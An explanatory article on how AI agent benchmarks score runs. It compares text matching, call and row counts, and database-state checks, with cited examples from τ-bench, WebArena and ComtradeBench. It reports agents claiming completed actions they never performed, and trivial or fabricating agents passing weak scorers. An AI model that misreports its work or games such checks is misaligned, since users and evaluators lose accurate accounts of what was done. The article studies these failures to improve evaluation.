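# When AI agent benchmarks score keywords and counts instead of verified outcomes

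## How a benchmark decides that an agent succeeded

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools as well as write text. A task might ask the agent to change a flight booking, repair a program or cancel an order in a shop's database. After each attempt, a program or another model, called the scorer, grades the result as a pass, a fail or a number. Developers publish the share of attempts that pass, and others compare these figures, which can be no more accurate than the scorer.

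Some scorers check whether the agent produced the result the task asked for. Others check for something easier to detect, such as a phrase in the agent's reply, a count of records or calls, or a success message from a tool. The second kind can pass a run that changed nothing in the database, or fail one that did everything the task required.

Older AI benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, were easier to mark because each answer could be checked against a key. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons agents are harder to mark. The benchmark has to supply a working environment and tools, which may themselves be faulty, and the agent's output is unstructured (a reply, some code, a set of edited files), so there is no simple answer key.

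### Agents, tool calls and the world state

An agent benchmark always tests a language model together with a surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness. This program gives the model its instructions, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, explains that a score measures the model and this program together.

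A tool call is a structured request, consisting of the name of a function and its arguments: "cancel order", say, with the order number 4417. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give a clean account of what happens next. Their benchmark simulates a customer-service desk for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The company's database is the world state, meaning what the environment actually holds, and neither the agent nor the simulated customer can look at it directly. The agent can read it or write to it only through tools, each of which is an ordinary Python function of the form

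(s, a) → (s′, o)

where s is the database before the call, a is the call with its arguments, s′ is the database after the call, and o is the observation, the text that the tool returns to the agent.

A call thus has two results, o and s′, and the agent receives only o. If the agent looks up an order, o holds the order's details and s′ is the same as s. If it tries to pay with a card that is not in the customer's profile, o is an error message. Many scoring errors come from mistaking o, or the agent's account of o, for s′.

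A trajectory records the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned during one run. It does not include the world state, which the benchmark has to save or query separately. Since a model's output varies between attempts, benchmarks often run the same task several times and score each run on its own.

### The evidence a scorer can read

The agent's final text is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is only the agent's own report of what it did. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The final text often doesn't match the outcome. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and sorted the 1,730 failed runs by their closing message. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed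 retail runs, the agent claimed to have completed an action although the run had not reached the required state. The share was 3% in the failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can independently check the state. These shares are estimates, because Advani sorted the messages with text patterns, which agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Advani calls such a run a "false success". The term describes the agent's message, not a scoring error. τ²-bench compares database states and had marked every one of these runs as a failure. A scorer that relied on the agent's closing message would have passed them.

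The list of calls shows what the agent asked the environment to do. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks on business and customer records, treats a rejected call as evidence of an attempt, not of a change. Its scorer therefore counts a required action only if the call executed successfully, but counts an attempt at a forbidden action against the agent even if the tool refused it.

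Tool outputs are better evidence than the agent's text because the environment produced them. But they are still only messages about the state, and a faulty tool can return "success" without having changed anything. To address this, *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects the execution trace, the outside services' own logs, and a snapshot of the environment after the run, using programs the agent cannot see.

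A benchmark can also score a run on its final state alone. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the usual method, called final-state evaluation. The task's author prepares a reference sequence of calls, and a run passes if it ends in a state equivalent to the one this sequence produces. A state-grounded check reads the world state itself rather than a message about it, and it can catch errors that other checks miss. In one run reported by Banerjee and colleagues, the agent put a $15.50 checkout through twice. The reply was acceptable, and the checks on the calls and their order passed. Only the state check failed, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155.

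Finally, a scorer can compare the state before the run with the state after it. This can catch unwanted changes to other records, which checking a single record at the end would miss. The comparison needs a known starting point, so benchmarks of this kind reset the environment before every run. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report on a voice model, describes an evaluator that first compares the final state with the expected one, then rejects any run that wrote outside a permitted set of changes. After these checks, it examines the dialogue and the tool trace, for instance to see whether the agent obtained confirmation before writing.

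### Proxies and the two ways to be wrong

Checking the final state properly takes work because someone has to specify, for every task, what the database should contain at the end and what should not have changed. A benchmark can instead score a proxy, which is an easily checked feature that stands in for the outcome the task asks for. According to Anthropic's guide, simple coded checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but their main weakness is that they can reject correct answers that take an unexpected form.

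A proxy can fail a run that succeeded, or it can pass a run in which the agent did not do the task, which is called a false pass. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example of a false pass from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent asked how long a route takes answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the scorer accepted this although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

A false failure is the reverse, a run that the scorer rejects although the agent did the task. Anthropic reports a borderline case from a flight-booking task in τ²-bench. Its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's written policy that allowed a better solution for the customer, but the scorer marked the run as a failure because it did not match the expected result. This is a false failure only if the task was to help the customer rather than to apply the policy as its author meant it. The wording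 of a task often leaves this kind of ambiguity in its scoring.

Zhu and colleagues place these errors in a larger scheme. They ask two things of a benchmark. Outcome validity holds when the evaluation result truly indicates task success. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure. They also state both as equivalences:

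- task validity: the agent has the target capability ⇔ the agent succeeds at the task
- outcome validity: the agent succeeds at the task ⇔ the scorer returns a positive result

The equivalence is stricter than the wording in prose because it also requires every success to produce a positive result. A scorer that never passes a failed run but rejects half of the successful ones does not meet it, even though its positive results do indicate success.

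SWE-bench Verified illustrates a failure of outcome validity. Agents must fix reported faults in real software, and the benchmark runs unit tests on each fix, but Zhu and colleagues point out that an incorrect fix can still pass. Their example for task validity is τ-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, which is the expected final state, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks with no knowledge of ticketing rules.

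That classification is debatable because it depends on how the task is described. If the task includes telling the customer that the change is impossible, then the silent agent did not do the task, and the fault is in outcome validity. When Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist built on the two properties to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven.

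### One task, seven runs, four checks

Suppose an agent is told to cancel order 4417 and tell the customer the refund, $52.10. It attempts the task seven times, in runs A to G, and four checks score every run. The first searches the agent's text for the string "$52.10". The second counts cancel calls and passes the run if there was exactly one. The third looks up order 4417 and passes the run if the order's status is "cancelled". The fourth also compares the database before and after the run, and passes the run only if nothing changed apart from the cancellation of 4417 and its refund.

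In runs B and C, the agent states the amount when it claims success. The error in run C left the order unchanged. In run E, the agent made a separate call for each of the two orders.

| Run | What the agent did | Task done? | Text contains "$52.10" | Exactly one cancel call | 4417 is cancelled | 4417 is cancelled, nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cancelled 4417 and stated the refund | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
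| B | Looked the order up and claimed success without cancelling | no | pass (wrong) | fail | fail | fail |
| C | Called the cancel tool, got an error and claimed success | no | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | fail | fail |
| D | Cancelled 4417 and gave the amount in words | yes | fail (wrong) | pass | pass | pass |
| E | Did both parts, but also cancelled order 4418 | no | pass (wrong) | fail | pass (wrong) | fail |
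| F | Listed every order and refund and cancelled nothing | no | pass (wrong) | fail | fail | fail |
| G | Cancelled 4417 and said nothing | no | fail | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) |
| | Verdicts that are right | | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The "Task done?" column reflects two decisions about what counts as success. Run D counts as done because a customer who reads "fifty-two dollars and ten cents" knows the refund amount. Run E counts as not done because it also cancelled order 4418. The instruction never mentioned that order, but nobody who asks for one cancellation wants two. Someone has to make decisions like these before scoring starts, because they are the standard for judging whether a score is wrong.

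The text check is the least accurate of the four. It has no access to the database, so it passes every run in which the right string appears, including the bare claim in B, the claim after an error in C, the extra cancellation in E and the indiscriminate list in F. It also rejects D, one of the two good runs, because of how the amount is written. Only two of its verdicts are correct. One of them is on run G, where the agent was silent and the other three checks are wrong.

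Counting calls and looking up order 4417 each give five correct verdicts, but they make different errors. The call count passes run C because it includes the request even though the request returned an error. It would also pass a run in which the agent cancelled the wrong order once, and fail a run in which the agent met a temporary error, tried again and succeeded. Looking up order 4417 avoids these mistakes, but it checks only that record, so it passes run E, where the customer also lost order 4418.

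Comparing the whole database before and after the run also catches run E. The only remaining error is run G, where the database is correct but the agent told the customer nothing. No database check can detect this, because half of the task was to tell the customer something.

Each check therefore misses something specific, which is predictable from the evidence it uses. The totals don't show how often such errors occur in practice, because the seven runs were chosen to make the checks disagree.

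The natural fix is to require several checks at once, as τ-bench does. Its reward is a product, r = r_action × r_output, in which the first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. In one of its retail tasks, the customer returns a water bottle and asks for two sums, and the scorer looks for "54.04" and "41.64" as substrings of the agent's replies. Of the seven runs above, such a rule would pass only A. It would correctly reject the silent run G but wrongly reject the good run D, so it would still be right on six of seven, with a false failure instead of a false pass. Yao and colleagues say that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful run, since the agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Run D suggests that it is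 not strictly necessary either. With a text check that accepted the amount in any form, the rule would judge all seven runs correctly, but it would still pass a run in which the agent cancels before the customer has agreed.

Banerjee and colleagues carry the same idea further. Each of their tasks has checks drawn from six families, covering the calls, their arguments, their order, the reply, the final state, and forbidden actions or changes. A run passes only if it passes every check for its task. For four of the systems they tested, a score based on the reply alone was 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the score under the full set of checks. That gap is relative to their own stricter scorer, which also has limits, since only 200 of the 555 tasks include any check on the state. Of the 555 tasks, 153 have no check on the reply, so a reply-only score cannot fail a run on them, which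 may account for part of the difference.

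## Searching the agent's text for an expected string

The simplest way to score an agent's reply is to search it for a string that the task's author wrote in advance. The search is almost instantaneous and needs no access to the environment. Benchmarks differ in how closely the reply must match the string, and each matching rule leads to different kinds of scoring errors.

### Four matching rules

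Suppose a customer asks how much a refund will be, and the correct answer is $5. The table lists four common rules, each with a wrong reply that would pass and a correct reply that would fail.

| Rule | When a reply passes | Wrong reply that passes | Correct reply that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole reply is "$5" | None, though "$5" may be a guess | "The refund is $5." |
| Substring match | "$5" occurs anywhere in the reply | "The refund is $50." | "The refund is five dollars." |
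| Keyword list | "refund" and "$5" both occur | "There is no refund on the $5 fee." | "You will get $5 back." |
| Normalised match | The whole reply equals "$5" once a program has put both into a common form, here by deleting everything except letters and digits | "5%" | "Five dollars" |

Small refinements remove some of these errors. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, matches strings only at word boundaries, so "10" does not match inside "100". Word-boundary matching would also separate "$5" from "$50", but a plain version would still find "$5" in "$5.99", because it treats the full stop as the end of a word. TimeWarp has a separate function for numeric answers, and another that fails a reply containing a forbidden string, which can catch a wrong answer only if the task's author anticipated it.

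Normalisation can also be more careful than in the table. A program that recognises amounts of money could treat "$5", "$5.00" and "five dollars" as equal and "5%" as different. But someone has to write such a program for each kind of answer the benchmark expects, and its mistakes affect every task with that kind of answer.

A match proves only that the agent's text contains the string. The agent may have guessed the string, copied it from the instructions or included it in a long list, rather than getting it from a tool, and nothing in the environment may have changed. This matters less when the user asks for a fact, because the reply is the outcome and a text search at least checks the right thing. But when the user asks for a cancellation, even a perfect matching rule would pass an agent that cancelled nothing, as in run B of the earlier example.

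### WebArena's rules and their errors

WebArena, the benchmark of website tasks from which the "45 + 8 minutes" example came, has three functions for scoring text answers. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses them, gives their definitions:

- exact_match: the reply passes only if it is identical to the reference answer.
- must_include: the reply passes if the reference answer occurs anywhere in it.
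- fuzzy_match: the reply passes if a language model decides that it means the same as the reference answer.

The original paper, *WebArena* (2023), assigns exact matching mainly to answers in a standard format, and must_include to unordered lists and answers in which certain key concepts matter. WebArena also contains deliberately impossible tasks. In one, the agent is asked for the telephone number of a shop whose website does not give one, and it should recognise that the task cannot be done.

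Zhu and colleagues found several faults in these rules. The must_include function checks only whether the reply contains the reference answer, so a reply passes even if it also includes any number of wrong answers. The function also ignores negation, so "the order was not shipped" matches "shipped". Exact matching rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. On impossible tasks, where the expected answer is "N/A", the model judge accepted an empty reply.

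The introduction to their paper attributes a 5.2% overestimate of agents' performance to string matching. Their detailed findings give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and name two causes, the tolerance of listed answers and the use of a model judge without checking its accuracy. The model judge also made the error on the "45 + 8 minutes" answer, which a substring search for "63" would have rejected. So 5.2% is best read as an upper estimate for WebArena's text scoring as a whole, and string matching accounts for an unknown part of it.

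That figure also covers only false passes. String rules produce false failures too, which lower the score, so the figure alone cannot show whether WebArena's published results were too high or too low overall.

### What WebArena Verified changed

In *WebArena Verified* (2025), El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues checked all 812 WebArena tasks. They rewrote ambiguous instructions, corrected evaluations that did not fit their tasks, and replaced substring matching with comparisons that account for data type. These changes reduced false failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. That figure reflects all the changes together, so it does not measure how many correct answers the old string rules had rejected.

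The new scorer no longer searches free text. The agent has to return a structured answer with named fields for the type of task, the status and any data it retrieved. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the documentation from ServiceNow, which maintains the benchmark, gives the example of a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns five pairs of month and count, but writes the months inconsistently, as "Jan", "Feb" and "March". A program converts them to "january", "february" and "march", converts the counts to numbers, then compares the whole structure with the expected one.

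This prevents differences in spelling from causing false failures. It also catches surplus entries, because the comparison covers everything in the data field. Under must_include, a reply that gave several different counts for January could have passed as long as one of them was right.

For impossible tasks, the agent must now choose a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", where it could previously give the catch-all answer "N/A". An empty reply fails because it lacks the required fields. The task-type field catches errors such as ServiceNow's example, in which an agent that should retrieve data only opens the page showing it. The original scorer passed this run because the agent had reached the page. The new scorer also requires the agent to report a retrieval, so the run fails.

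Both fields are still the agent's own statements about what it did, so for tasks that change something, the scorer also examines a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website, which doesn't depend on the agent's wording. The scorer's check includes each request's address, method and response status.

With this repair, a correct answer in the wrong format now fails. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes the remedy, which is to state the required format in the agent's instructions. Zhu and colleagues consider ignoring a stated format a real failure. That is reasonable if the user needs the format, for instance because another program will read the answer. It is less convincing if only the scorer needs the format, since the score then partly measures compliance with the scorer's requirements. The difference may be small in practice, because current models rarely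 have trouble producing valid structured output.

The traffic check can also reject good work. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a system that can operate websites through their programming interfaces as well as through a browser. Baya can create the forum post a task asks for, but it does not send the browser request that WebArena Verified checks for. To score Baya fairly, the paper combines the revised instructions with WebArena's older outcome checks. Browser agents do not normally have this problem. *Web$hell* (2026), for instance, reports results from the new scorer on 789 of the 812 tasks.

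### Listing every possible answer in τ-bench

τ-bench compares databases and also searches the agent's messages for required strings, but it doesn't limit what else the messages may contain. Zhu and colleagues point out that the required string is sometimes as short as "4", and in some tasks is copied word for word from the database.

An artificial agent used to test this outputs all the data it can reach and does nothing else. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The database comparison could not catch it because reading data leaves the database unchanged.

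Most of these passes do not come from string matching, because the agent that returns empty responses already passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Listing the data therefore adds 2 percentage points in the airline tasks and 3.6 in the retail tasks. These figures match the shares of tasks in which, by Zhu and colleagues' count, the required string is text from the database. In their summary, Zhu and colleagues attribute a 40% overestimate to answer listing. That is the listing agent's total score on the airline tasks, and it is far higher than the substring check's contribution.

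The figures show what the scorer would accept, but not whether ordinary agents were passing in this way. An agent trying to help a customer would rarely recite the whole database, but it might well mention several amounts in one long reply, and the substring check would not distinguish the amount it recommended from the others.

### AgentProp-Bench and its substring rule

Zhu and colleagues looked for faults in particular rules. Another approach is to have a person grade a sample of runs and measure how often the string rule agrees with those grades. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) did this for AgentProp-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 tasks. Of these, 1,900 involve simulated tools for calendars, weather and medical records, and the other 100 are general questions. The paper covers 2,300 runs from nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

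To study how errors spread through an agent's work, the benchmark introduces them deliberately. Before the agent's first tool call runs, a program replaces an important argument with one that is valid but wrong. If the agent asks for the weather in London, for example, the tool may receive "Manchester". The tool then returns a plausible answer to the wrong question, and the agent may or may not notice.

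The substring rule compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. It marks the agent's answer as correct if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the first 20 characters of the reference occur in the first 200 characters of the answer;
- any word of the reference longer than three characters occurs anywhere in the answer.

The second condition is very permissive. Suppose the reference is "London: 14°C with light rain" and the agent replies "Manchester has 11°C and light winds". The city, temperature and weather are all wrong, but the answer passes because both texts contain "light", and "with" alone would also have been enough.

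To test the rule, the paper's first author graded 100 runs in which the program had attempted such a replacement. The runs included 10 to 12 from each model and covered the calendar, weather and medical tasks. The author marked an answer as correct if its core fact matched the reference, whatever the wording. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini) also graded the answers by this criterion, and the majority decided their joint verdict.

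The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which was 0.049 for the substring rule and 0.432 for the three models. On the runs with deliberate errors, the substring rule also overstated the share of correct answers by 34 percentage points, enough to reverse the comparison with ordinary runs. A reader who trusted the rule would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the errors did harm.

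### Cohen's kappa

The plain percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading, because two graders will agree on some runs by luck. In the sample of 100, the human marked 62 answers as incorrect. A useless scorer that failed every run would therefore agree with the human 62% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of runs on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

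The verdicts of the three models and the human in AgentProp-Bench were as follows:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Models: incorrect | 19 | 56 | 75 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

They agreed on 19 + 56 = 75 runs, so p_o is 0.75. By chance, both would say "correct" in 0.25 × 0.38 = 0.095 of the runs and "incorrect" in 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.465, so p_e is 0.56. This gives

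κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.19 / 0.44 ≈ 0.432.

The three models thus achieved a little over two-fifths of the possible improvement over chance agreement, and the substring rule achieved about one-twentieth. The scorer that fails every run has p_o = p_e = 0.62, so its κ is 0. The models were also too strict. In 19 of their 25 disagreements with the human, they rejected an answer that the human had accepted.

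Kappa (κ) can also mislead, particularly when nearly all runs have the same correct verdict. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, uses a model to judge the simulated user's conduct. A human judge passed the simulated user in 90 of 100 runs. The model agreed on 73 of those passes and 4 of the 10 failures, or 77% of runs. Chance alone would produce 73.2% agreement, so κ is only 0.142. With so few failures in the sample, κ depends heavily on a handful of verdicts.

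This cannot explain the low figure for the substring rule, because the human verdicts in AgentProp-Bench split 38 to 62, which leaves plenty of examples of each verdict.

### How far the AgentProp-Bench result generalises

The human labels are the weakest part of the evidence. The paper's first author supplied all 100. A second person independently graded only seven of the runs and agreed on six. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

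Poor labels probably don't explain the whole difference between the two scorers. Random labelling mistakes would also lower κ for the three models, which still reached 0.432 with the same labels. A more serious concern is that the human and the models worked from the same written criterion, whereas the substring rule could not apply any criterion. This favours the models if the criterion is questionable, but that seems a minor objection for one as plain as "the core fact is correct".

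The estimates are also imprecise. The paper gives a 95% interval for the three models of 0.239 to 0.622 in one place and about 0.28 to 0.58 in another. Both intervals are well above 0.049, so the ranking of the two scorers is more certain than the size of the gap.

The deliberate errors probably made failures unusually hard for a keyword rule to detect. When a tool returns information about the wrong city, the agent tends to write a fluent reply on the right subject that uses most of the expected words but gets the facts wrong. A keyword rule would catch more of the failures in which an agent gives up, reports an error or answers a different question.

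The rule is also much looser than those in the benchmarks described above. The paper claims that it mirrors common practice, but WebArena's must_include requires the whole reference answer, and τ-bench requires every expected string. Neither would pass a reply just for sharing the word "with" or "light" with the reference. The κ of 0.049 therefore applies only to this rule on these runs, not to those benchmarks.

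Results for a stricter set of rules are very different. *TimeWarp* compared its own matching functions, which cover 229 of its 231 goals, with GPT-5.1's verdicts and found 99.87% agreement. The comparison used a model where AgentProp-Bench used a human, and it reports plain agreement, which can be high simply because most of the runs deserve the same verdict. Even so, the result strongly suggests that string matching can do better than chance.

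*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* nevertheless recommends abandoning substring rules, calling them "worse than coin flips". But a κ slightly above 0 means slightly better than chance, and a test of one very loose rule does not show that all the others should be dropped. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, considers string checks appropriate in some cases, but it scores 90 of its tasks with a model judge on the grounds that string checks are often too brittle for arbitrary text.

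AgentProp-Bench itself relies on the substring rule for one of its main results. The paper tested a monitoring program that watches for signs of trouble and can make the agent abstain. With the monitor, GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrong answers, as scored by the substring rule, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. The paper acknowledges that no human checked either rate, but argues that the difference is sound because the same rule scored both groups.

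That argument assumes that the rule makes errors equally often with and without the monitor, which is doubtful because the monitor changes what the agent writes. Even if the error rates were equal, a rule that passes many wrong answers and fails some right ones would make the two groups look more alike than they are, and a rule that barely separates right from wrong should show almost no difference. The 23-point drop may therefore reflect changes in the agent's wording as well as its accuracy.

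AgentProp-Bench does offer a warning for other benchmarks that combine free-text answers, a matching rule that accepts common words, and failed answers that stay on topic. Users of such a benchmark should not trust its string scores until someone has compared a sample of them with human verdicts.

### When a string check is sound

String checks cost almost nothing, so a developer can score every run, including the very large numbers that training requires. They also give the same result on the same text every time. A model judge costs money for each verdict and may score the same text differently the next time. If someone finds a mistake in a string rule, they can correct it and rescore all the stored runs, and anyone else can repeat the calculation.

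A string rule can be repeatable and still inaccurate. If it wrongly rejects "five dollars", it will do so in every run, so the error does not average out over many attempts as random errors would.

The errors become negligible if the expected string is long, random and available only to an agent that has done the task. "Capture the flag" security exercises meet these conditions. The organiser hides a string, the flag, in a system that the agent has to break into, and the agent submits it as proof of entry. The flag can be written in only one way, so scoring doesn't have to allow for paraphrases. Zhu and colleagues examined Cybench, a benchmark built from such exercises, and found that its tasks state the required format and that its answers are too complex to guess.

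The probability of a lucky match shows why length matters. Suppose the expected string has n characters, each drawn at random from k possible symbols, and the scorer searches a text of N random characters from the same set. The string could begin at N − n + 1 places in the text, and it matches at any one of them with probability 1/kⁿ. The chance of at least one match is therefore approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − 1/kⁿ)^(N − n + 1).

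For a text of 1,000 random characters, this gives:

| Expected string | Possible symbols | Chance of a lucky match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 10 | practically certain |
| 3 digits | 10 | about 63% |
| 6 digits | 10 | about 0.1% |
| 32 hexadecimal characters | 16 | about 3 in 10³⁶ |

The chance of an accidental match with a short answer can be much higher than the formula suggests, because real replies are not random. An agent working on a shop's website will mention prices and quantities from that website, and the expected answer is often one of them. A random flag avoids this problem because it has no connection with anything else the agent might write. Even a million separate guesses at a 32-character flag would have almost no chance of success. The calculation does not apply to a flag that is a readable phrase, which an agent might partly guess.

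An agent cannot guess a long, random flag, but it can still pass without breaking into anything if it finds the flag in a published solution or a carelessly exposed file. The check is therefore reliable only if the organiser has protected the flag well, which the matching rule cannot test.

Benchmarks outside security can use the same idea. Suppose a shop's system generates a random confirmation code when it cancels an order and reveals the code only in its response to the cancellation call. If the code appears in the agent's reply, the agent almost certainly made the call. This is much better evidence than the word "cancelled" or the amount of the refund, both of which the agent could write without calling any tool. But the code shows that the order was cancelled only if the tool works properly.

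## Counting records, calls or files without checking them

Many tasks end in a set of things, such as rows in a file, records in a database or calls to a tool. A scorer can check such a set without reading what it contains. Suppose an agent has to export a shop's 40 orders from March to a file. Three cheap checks are available:

- A count check passes the run if the file has 40 rows, or at least 40.
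- A presence check passes the run if the file exists.
- A format check passes the run if the file is well formed, for instance if every row has an order number, a date and an amount.

A file of 40 invented orders passes all three checks, and so does a file of 40 real orders from April. A count depends only on the number of rows. The format check excludes rows that do not look like orders, but none of the checks compares a row with the shop's database.

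Checks that only count lines or look for a file can also fail correct work. If a check expects 40 lines, a correct export of 40 records fails when a header brings it to 41. A correct file saved under an unexpected name fails a check for the expected filename.

Count checks are better at rejecting runs than at accepting them. If there were 40 orders in March and the exported file has 31 rows, a grader can tell without reading them that the export is incomplete. This works only if the figure of 40 comes from a source other than the agent.

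### How ComtradeBench scored a submission

In ComtradeBench, the agent supplied the figure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) built and released this benchmark, then audited it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent collects trade records from a simulated data service that delivers them in pages. The service sometimes returns a temporary error, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. The agent should fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the repeats and totals, and submit the cleaned records. It also submits a log of what it did and metadata that includes the number of rows.

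A program generates all the data from the task name and a seed number, so anyone can regenerate the correct records for any run. The original scorer never used these records. It awarded up to 100 points under six headings. For correctness, it compared the number of submitted lines with the row count in the agent's own metadata. For robustness, it gave credit for a logged retry, whether or not the retry recovered any records.

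To test the scorer, Zhang and colleagues prepared three submissions for a task with 2,345 records. All three had the same log and the same form of metadata, and the row count given in each was correct.

| Heading | Maximum | Empty file | 2,345 invented records | 2,345 correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Completeness | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Robustness | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
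| Efficiency | 15 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Data quality | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Observability | 10 | 4.33 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| Total, as a fraction of 100 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The invented records received the same marks as the correct ones under every heading. The empty file's low mark for correctness triggered a rule that halved its marks for efficiency and observability, but it still scored almost two-thirds of the total, with full marks for completeness.

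Another test paired correct records with a self-report that contradicted them, and the score fell by 0.398. This drop seems to come from a run on a smaller task, where the correct file scored 0.980 and the empty file 0.645. If so, the correct records with the wrong self-report scored about 0.58, lower than the empty file. A wrong row count matters because someone may rely on it later, but users would probably still prefer the correct records to an empty file.

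The score also served as a reward for training language models. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts and the training program reinforces those that score above average. One model with 7 billion parameters began near the maximum reward, and its attempts all received almost the same score, so the program had almost nothing to reinforce.

### Comparing the records with the true set

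The repaired scorer compares the submitted records with the regenerated ones and reports a figure called F1. It combines two fractions:

- precision, P: the number of distinct correct records in the submission, divided by the number of submitted rows;
- recall, R: the same number, divided by the number of records in the true set.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Repeated records and rows of totals count as errors, so they lower precision. Missing records lower recall. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high. So an agent cannot get a good score by submitting only one record it is sure of, which would give perfect precision, or everything it saw, which might give perfect recall.

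Suppose the true set has ten records. The table compares F1 with two count checks.

| Submission | Rows | Precision | Recall | F1 | Row count matches the agent's metadata | At least ten rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten records | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | pass | pass |
| Ten invented records | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| Eight correct records, three repeats and a total | 12 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | pass | pass |
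| Seven correct records | 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | pass | fail |
| All ten records, but the metadata says 12 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | fail | pass |

An empty submission gets an F1 of 0 here. Neither count check distinguishes the complete set from the invented one. Matching the agent's own count cannot reject the incomplete file. Requiring at least ten rows does, but it accepts the file padded with repeats.

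F1 depends on the rule used to match records. In ComtradeBench, every true record has a known identifier, which makes matching easy. But any scorer that compared only identifiers would accept a record with a real identifier and the wrong amount.

F1 also doesn't measure the agent's honesty. An agent that submits an empty file and says it could not fetch the data scores 0, and so does one that invents every record. A user would much prefer the honest failure. F1 is still an improvement on the original scorer, which gave the invented records 0.987 and the empty file 0.648.

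### When the surrounding program does the work

Even with better scoring, ComtradeBench did not test the models, because the scaffold made most of the decisions. In the published version, this program retried after errors, requested pages until none were left, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The model only filled in a few slots in a template, such as which query to run and when to stop.

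On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude, which come from different companies, both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with fixed rules and no language model scored 96.8. On the task with several pages, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B received the same score on every seed, despite their very different sizes.

In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the count-based marks lack outcome validity. The scaffold also undermines task validity, because it lets a script without a model do the task.

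Zhang and colleagues separated the two problems by testing seven models on one task with five seeds. The task was to remove duplicates from 25 records. Each model ran with the original scaffold and again with a slim one that left every decision to the model. Both scorers graded every run.

| Scaffold | Model | Original scorer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Each of the seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
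| Slim | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Slim | Claude-Fable-5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Slim | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| Slim | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Slim | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Slim | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| Slim | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models tied under both scorers. Their submissions were byte-for-byte identical on every seed, so no scorer that used only the submissions could have distinguished the models. The F1 of 1.000 was accurate because the records were correct, but the scaffold had produced those records.

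Changing only the scaffold separated the models, but the original scorer then graded them inaccurately. Llama submitted no correct records but received 0.523, not far below GPT-4o, which solved two runs in five. GPT-5 scored 0.180 less than Claude-Sonnet-4.6 although both submitted perfect data, so the gap cannot reflect the accuracy of the data. Some of it could reflect efficiency or record-keeping, which F1 does not measure but a user might care about.

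With both changes, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and the other two scored 0. This is a coarse result from a single easy task, but it shows differences between the models that the published setup did not reveal.

### The identification argument

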